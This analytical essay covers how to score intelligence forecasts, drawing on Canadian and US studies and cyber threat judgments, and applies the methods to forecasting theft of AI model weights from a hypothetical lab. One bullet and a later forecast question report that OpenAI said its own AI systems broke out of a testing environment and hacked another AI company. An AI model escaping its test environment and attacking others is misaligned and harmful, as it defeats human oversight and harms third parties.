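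An assessment can turn out right or wrong regardless of how well it is written. In a hypothetical group of ten labs identical to Lab A, each faces a 40 per cent chance of theft in a given year, and thieves copy the weights of four. One analyst describes every source, states every assumption and estimates a 40 per cent chance of theft for each lab. Another offers no evidence and writes "They will never get in", which amounts to 0 per cent.

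The second analyst is right about six of the ten labs. On any one of those six, this analyst scores better than the careful analyst, 0 against 0.16 (lower is better). Over all ten labs, the careful analyst scores better, 0.24 against 0.40. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of a report's quality, whether it is an unexpected theft or a year in which nothing happened.

A report's quality and accuracy can differ for reasons other than luck. A report that meets all nine tradecraft standards can still be wrong if it depends on planted evidence, and a careless writer may be right because they know the attacker well.

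### The Canadian forecasts

The largest published record comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. From March 2005 to December 2011, the analysts put a numerical probability beside each forecast in the internal versions of their reports. One forecast was that two countries were "very unlikely [1/10]" to start an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the division then judged whether each event had happened.

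The average Brier score was 0.074, which is very good. In 94 per cent of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent. Mandel and Barnes also split the score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The variance, 0.240, is the score someone would have received by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The analysts' discrimination reduced that score by about three quarters. In earlier research by Philip Tetlock, the best political experts achieved a reduction of about a fifth.

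The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they judged likely happened even more often than they forecast, and events they judged unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was greater on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policy, perhaps because analysts expect more trouble if they get those wrong. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of it afterwards by making the probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75 per cent to 90 and 25 per cent to 10. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 13 percentage points to 5. But they derived the correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it. The correction also turned 10 per cent into zero, which would be reckless in a forecast of model weight theft.

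The 1,514 forecasts remained from an initial set of 3,881 judgments. About a quarter of the judgments explained events instead of predicting them, and 15 per cent were conditional. Of the other 2,315, the analysts gave no number for 372 because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague to translate into one. The outcomes of another 381 were unclear, usually because the forecast was imprecise. When Mandel and Barnes included the vague forecasts and counted them as 50 per cent, the score rose to 0.097, which is somewhat worse.

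In the follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) had a bigger problem with vagueness and could translate the wording of only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts into probabilities. Those forecasts were again accurate and underconfident, and they found no sign that this was mainly because the topics were easy. The reports' key judgments did as well as the other forecasts.

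In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, a review of the Canadian research, Mandel and Irwin (2021) calculated that the forecasts become substantially less accurate if readers rely on their own interpretation of the verbal probability terms. They add that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts.

### Scoring vague reports

Most published forecasts don't give numerical probabilities, so researchers have to infer them. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) asked experienced readers what probability a document implied for each event it mentioned. Other people, who had not seen the document, judged whether the event had happened. The researchers applied this method to 14 documents, which included the public key judgments of two US National Intelligence Estimates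 and analysis from two private publishers, Stratfor and Jane's.

The outcomes were hard to judge. One estimate predicted that outsiders would not be "a major driver of violence" in Iraq, and reasonable people can disagree about what counts as major. When two raters both gave an answer, they agreed 79 per cent of the time.

For the 187 events with a usable outcome, the average distance between probability and outcome was 0.356. This looks poor, since answering 50 per cent every time would give 0.5. The estimate on Iraq's stability did especially badly. Its readers inferred an average probability of 62 per cent for events that happened and 58 per cent for events that didn't.

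Yet the documents were fairly well calibrated overall. Lehner and colleagues explain that authors leave out obvious forecasts and prefer to write about what they think will happen, so most probabilities fell between 70 and 90 per cent. If every forecast were 75 per cent and perfectly calibrated, the average distance between forecast and outcome would still be 0.375. A high error score can therefore reflect hard questions as much as bad analysts, so comparing scores from different question sets is risky.

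Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, avoided that problem by comparing two methods on the same questions. They took 99 questions from 41 classified US reports and posted them on a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran on a secure network. Participants used points to trade shares in each outcome, and the price served as the group's probability. Five experienced analysts read the reports and inferred the probabilities they implied.

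The average error was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. The market had newer information, because the researchers posted the questions at least 13 days after the reports came out. But newer information probably explains only part of the market's advantage, which was smaller after longer delays and remained when the readers took recent events into account.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and doubted that the study had measured the reports at all. The readers had given their own forecasts before reading each report, and the forecasts they then inferred from the reports correlated strongly with their own (0.52). Their own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's (Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188), although each reader worked alone. The inferred forecasts scored 0.252, no better than answering 50 per cent every time.

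Mandel attributes the poor scores to the difficulty of inferring a number from a whole report. That is plausible, but the reports may also have been wrong. The data can't separate these explanations because readers sometimes disagreed widely about what a report predicted. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, their inferences differed by 50 percentage points or more. This is a serious criticism of the reports, because nobody can fairly score a report if trained analysts can't agree on what it predicts.

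The studies all measured calibration in a similar way, so it is possible to compare them roughly:

| Source of the probabilities | Forecasts | Typical gap between probability and frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts' own numbers (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) | 1,514 | 13 points |
| Inferred from 14 published documents (Lehner and colleagues) | 187 | 13 points |
| Inferred from 41 US reports (Stastny and Lehner) | 99 | 31 points |
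| Prediction market on the same 99 questions (Stastny and Lehner) | 99 | 22 points |

The results in the last two rows are so poor mainly because both methods predicted far too many events. The calibration figures imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who answered "no" to every question would have had an average error of about 0.18, well below the market's 0.302, but would have missed all 18. By the Brier score, which penalizes false certainty more heavily, this person would have done only about as well as the market.

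### ICD 203 and accuracy

None of these studies tests whether reports that comply with ICD 203 are more accurate than reports that don't. The Canadian analysts, who did well, were not subject to the directive. The 41 American reports, published between 2012 and 2014 under the directive's first version, appear to have done badly. This doesn't show that the standards are harmful, because the American reports addressed different and probably harder questions.

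A proper test would be fairly simple because ODNI's reviewers have already graded thousands of reports. Researchers could score the forecasts in those reports and check whether the highly graded reports had more accurate forecasts. Mandel suggested an experiment in which some analysts answer questions with ICD 203's seven terms and others answer the same questions with numbers. That experiment would test the terms but not ICD 203's other requirements.

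The evidence for training in probability is better than the evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). *Developing expert political judgment* found that less than an hour of such training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in forecasting tournaments, while the experiments on ACH found no gain in accuracy.

Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) write in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the intelligence community resist scoring and prefer expert reviews of past work. They warn that in other complex fields, experts who rely only on such reviews often learn the wrong lessons. *Assessing estimative accuracy* argues that scoring is more practical than most people assume and proposes extending it to judgments about present facts. For Lab A, the judgment that "criminals broke into the supplier" could be scored if investigators later identify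 the intruder.

### The record of cyber judgments

Few public cyber judgments can be scored. One of the clearest dates from 12 March 2013, when DNI James Clapper presented the agencies' annual threat assessment to the U.S. Senate (2013). According to *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List*, the agencies saw a "remote chance" of a major cyberattack on US critical infrastructure in the next two years. They defined such an attack as one causing long-term, wide-scale disruption of services, such as a regional power failure. GBH's *Is all the talk about cyberwarfare just hype* (2013) quotes a second judgment from the same assessment, that Russia and China were "unlikely" to launch such an attack outside a conflict or crisis that they believed threatened their vital interests.

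In the third judgment, from 29 January 2014, the agencies predicted attacks that delete data or disable systems would become more likely as the tools spread (excerpted in Atlantic Council, 2014).

This table borrows its ranges from the 2015 version of ICD 203:

| Judgment | Range | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remote chance" of a major attack on infrastructure by March 2015 | 1–5% | No known attack of this kind | 0.0001–0.0025 |
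| Russia and China "unlikely" to launch one outside a crisis | 20–45% | No known attack of this kind | 0.04–0.20 |
| Destructive attacks will become more likely | None | Hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures in November 2014 | Impossible to score |

The first judgment gets an almost perfect score, but so would nearly any low number. A forecaster who had said 0.1 per cent would have scored slightly better, and one who had said 10 per cent would have scored 0.01, which is still excellent. The chance of a quiet two years was 97 per cent if the right figure was 3 per cent, and 90 per cent if it was 10 per cent, so one quiet period is not enough to distinguish between them. After 30 such forecasts and no attacks, the evidence would favour 3 per cent by about nine to one.

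The first two judgments also can't both be right on the later scale. An attack by Russia or China would be a major attack, so it can't have a 20 per cent chance if the chance of any major attack is at most 5 per cent. The writers presumably used "unlikely" in a looser sense. The judgment about Russia and China also made an exception for crises, which would have been hard to check. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and if Russian hackers had attacked the American power grid that summer, the agencies could have argued that this was a crisis and that their judgment still held.

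The third judgment was arguably right, since the attack on Sony was a prominent case. But the judgment describes a change in likelihood, and a single attack doesn't prove that the likelihood rose. The agencies themselves mentioned an attack in March 2013, before the prediction, that damaged tens of thousands of computers in South Korea.

The agencies' February 2015 *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, reproduced by beSpacific, gave the likelihood of a catastrophic attack "from any particular actor". That wording makes the overall risk sound smaller than it is. If each of ten actors independently had a 3 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 26 per cent.

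The next judgment to be scored dates from May 2025, when the NCSC said fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027, which means a probability of about 25 to 35 per cent on the British scale. The judgment will score between 0.06 and 0.12 if no such attack has happened by the end of December 2026, and between 0.42 and 0.56 if one has. The score may depend on who decides what counts as "fully automated".

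### Why weight theft is hard to score

None of these attacks could have stayed secret, because a regional power failure is obvious to everyone in it. A copied file is not, and this can make the wrong analyst look right. Suppose that only one of the four thefts from the ten labs ever becomes known. Anyone who scores the two analysts will then count nine labs as safe:

| Forecast for each lab | Brier score if all four thefts are known | Brier score if only one is known |
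|---|---|---|
| 40% (the careful analyst) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0% ("They will never get in") | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The careless analyst now gets the better score. A lab that chose its advisers by their public record would choose the wrong one, and an agency that used these scores to correct its analysts' calibration would teach them to give probabilities that are far too low. Public reporting makes the problem worse because security firms tend to report unusual attacks on famous victims.

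Waiting helps a little, because Lab A could keep the question about 2027 open for several years and change the score if a theft comes to light. Mandel and Barnes tried assigning partial values to unclear outcomes, such as 0.25 for an event that probably didn't happen. Lab A's analyst could do the same, but would have to choose the value using much the same beliefs that produced the forecast.

The estimate of 40 per cent combines a 50 per cent chance that a state tries with an 80 per cent chance that it succeeds. If 2027 ends without a theft, either no state tried or one tried and failed. The analyst should lower the chance of an attempt in the first case and the chance of success in the second, but may never learn which happened because failed attempts are usually secret too.

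There are also few labs to learn from. Five labs over ten years provide only 50 yearly outcomes. If each lab had a 3 per cent risk of theft each year, there would be a 22 per cent chance of seeing no thefts in that time, even if every theft were detected. Over the ten years, the attackers, models and defences would also have changed so much that the early results would hardly apply.

Finally, a good warning can lead people to prevent the event it forecasts. Suppose the board reads the estimate of 40 per cent and upgrades Lab A to SL4 in March, which cuts the chance of theft to 15 per cent. If nobody steals the weights, the original forecast looks like a false alarm. The analyst can avoid this by closing the first forecast on the day of the upgrade and recording a new one. But labs act most quickly on the highest warnings, so those forecasts will least often run their full term.

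### Partial substitutes

Lab A can still score forecasts of events it will be able to observe, and the easiest of these are its own attack exercises. Each quarter, one outside team tries to get the dummy file out and another tries to reach the server with the weights. If the analyst gives a probability of success before each test, Lab A will have 24 scored forecasts after three years. These scores measure how well the analyst knows Lab A's technical defences, but not whether the analyst can judge a state's intentions. The outside teams also can't use some methods available to a state, such as bribing an engineer's family or using intercepted messages. The results are less informative if the security staff know when a test will take place.

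Exercises could also check a lab's security level if the level were defined numerically. The *Security Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, counts a lab as secure against a class of attacker if the lab has a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attempt to steal its weights in under two months. In 20 exercises simulating such attempts, a lab that just met this standard should lose its weights about once, and would lose them four or more times less than 2 per cent of the time. RAND's "likely" doesn't allow this calculation. But 20 two-month exercises in a row would take more than three years, and the lab's defences would change in that time.

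Intermediate events are closer to real attacks. There were several in 2026:

- In April a group of users reportedly got into Anthropic's Mythos by guessing where it was, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.
- In July OpenAI said that its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*.
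- In September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models.

An analyst who had put the chance of each at 2 per cent in January would have had good reason to rethink. Such events are common enough to produce a record within a few years. But none of the three was a state copying weights, and an analyst who is good at predicting distillation may be bad at predicting theft. A successful distillation campaign could even make theft less likely.

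Analysts can also forecast whether a lab will *disclose* a theft. That question has a definite answer by its deadline, so anyone can score the forecast. But it combines the chance of a theft with the chances that the lab discovers it in time and admits it. If the chance of theft is 40 per cent, and the lab would discover half of all thefts before the deadline and announce half of those, the right forecast of a disclosure is 10 per cent. An analyst could be perfectly calibrated on disclosures without knowing how often thefts occur.

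### Existing forecasts of weight theft

A few public forecasts exist on Manifold, where people bet with play money, and Metaculus, where they submit probabilities. These values are dated and may have changed a good deal since.

The question closest to Lab A's is Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce*. It resolves as yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* concerns whether the "swarm" of AI agents in the July incident took any of OpenAI's weights. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* covers any frontier developer up to 2030.

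| Question | Forecast | Date of the forecast | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four labs discloses a theft before 2027 (Manifold) | 41% | 9 May 2026 | 36 |
| Confirmation before 2027 that AI agents took OpenAI's weights in July (Metaculus) | 7% | 9 September 2026 | 14 |
| A Russian actor publicly blamed for a theft before 2030 (Manifold) | 50% | December 2025 | 3 |

The 50 per cent estimate on Russia carries almost no information because only three people had traded. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system*, a broader question about thefts and leaks before 2030, had only six forecasters.

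The 41 per cent chance of an announced theft looks too high. If labs discovered and announced half of all thefts by the deadline, and at most one theft occurred, it would imply an 82 per cent chance of a theft. One trader, apparently a computer program, calculated an 18 per cent chance of an announcement, which would imply a 36 per cent chance of a theft, and bet against the higher figure. Both figures cover four labs and every kind of cyberattacker, so the chance that an OC4 operation steals the weights of one particular lab should be lower still.

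Lab A's analyst therefore can't take a probability from any of these markets, but could use the first one as a check by working out what chance of disclosure the 40 per cent estimate implies and explaining any large difference from the current price. That market will also have an outcome to score on 1 January 2027, which the question about Lab A may never have.
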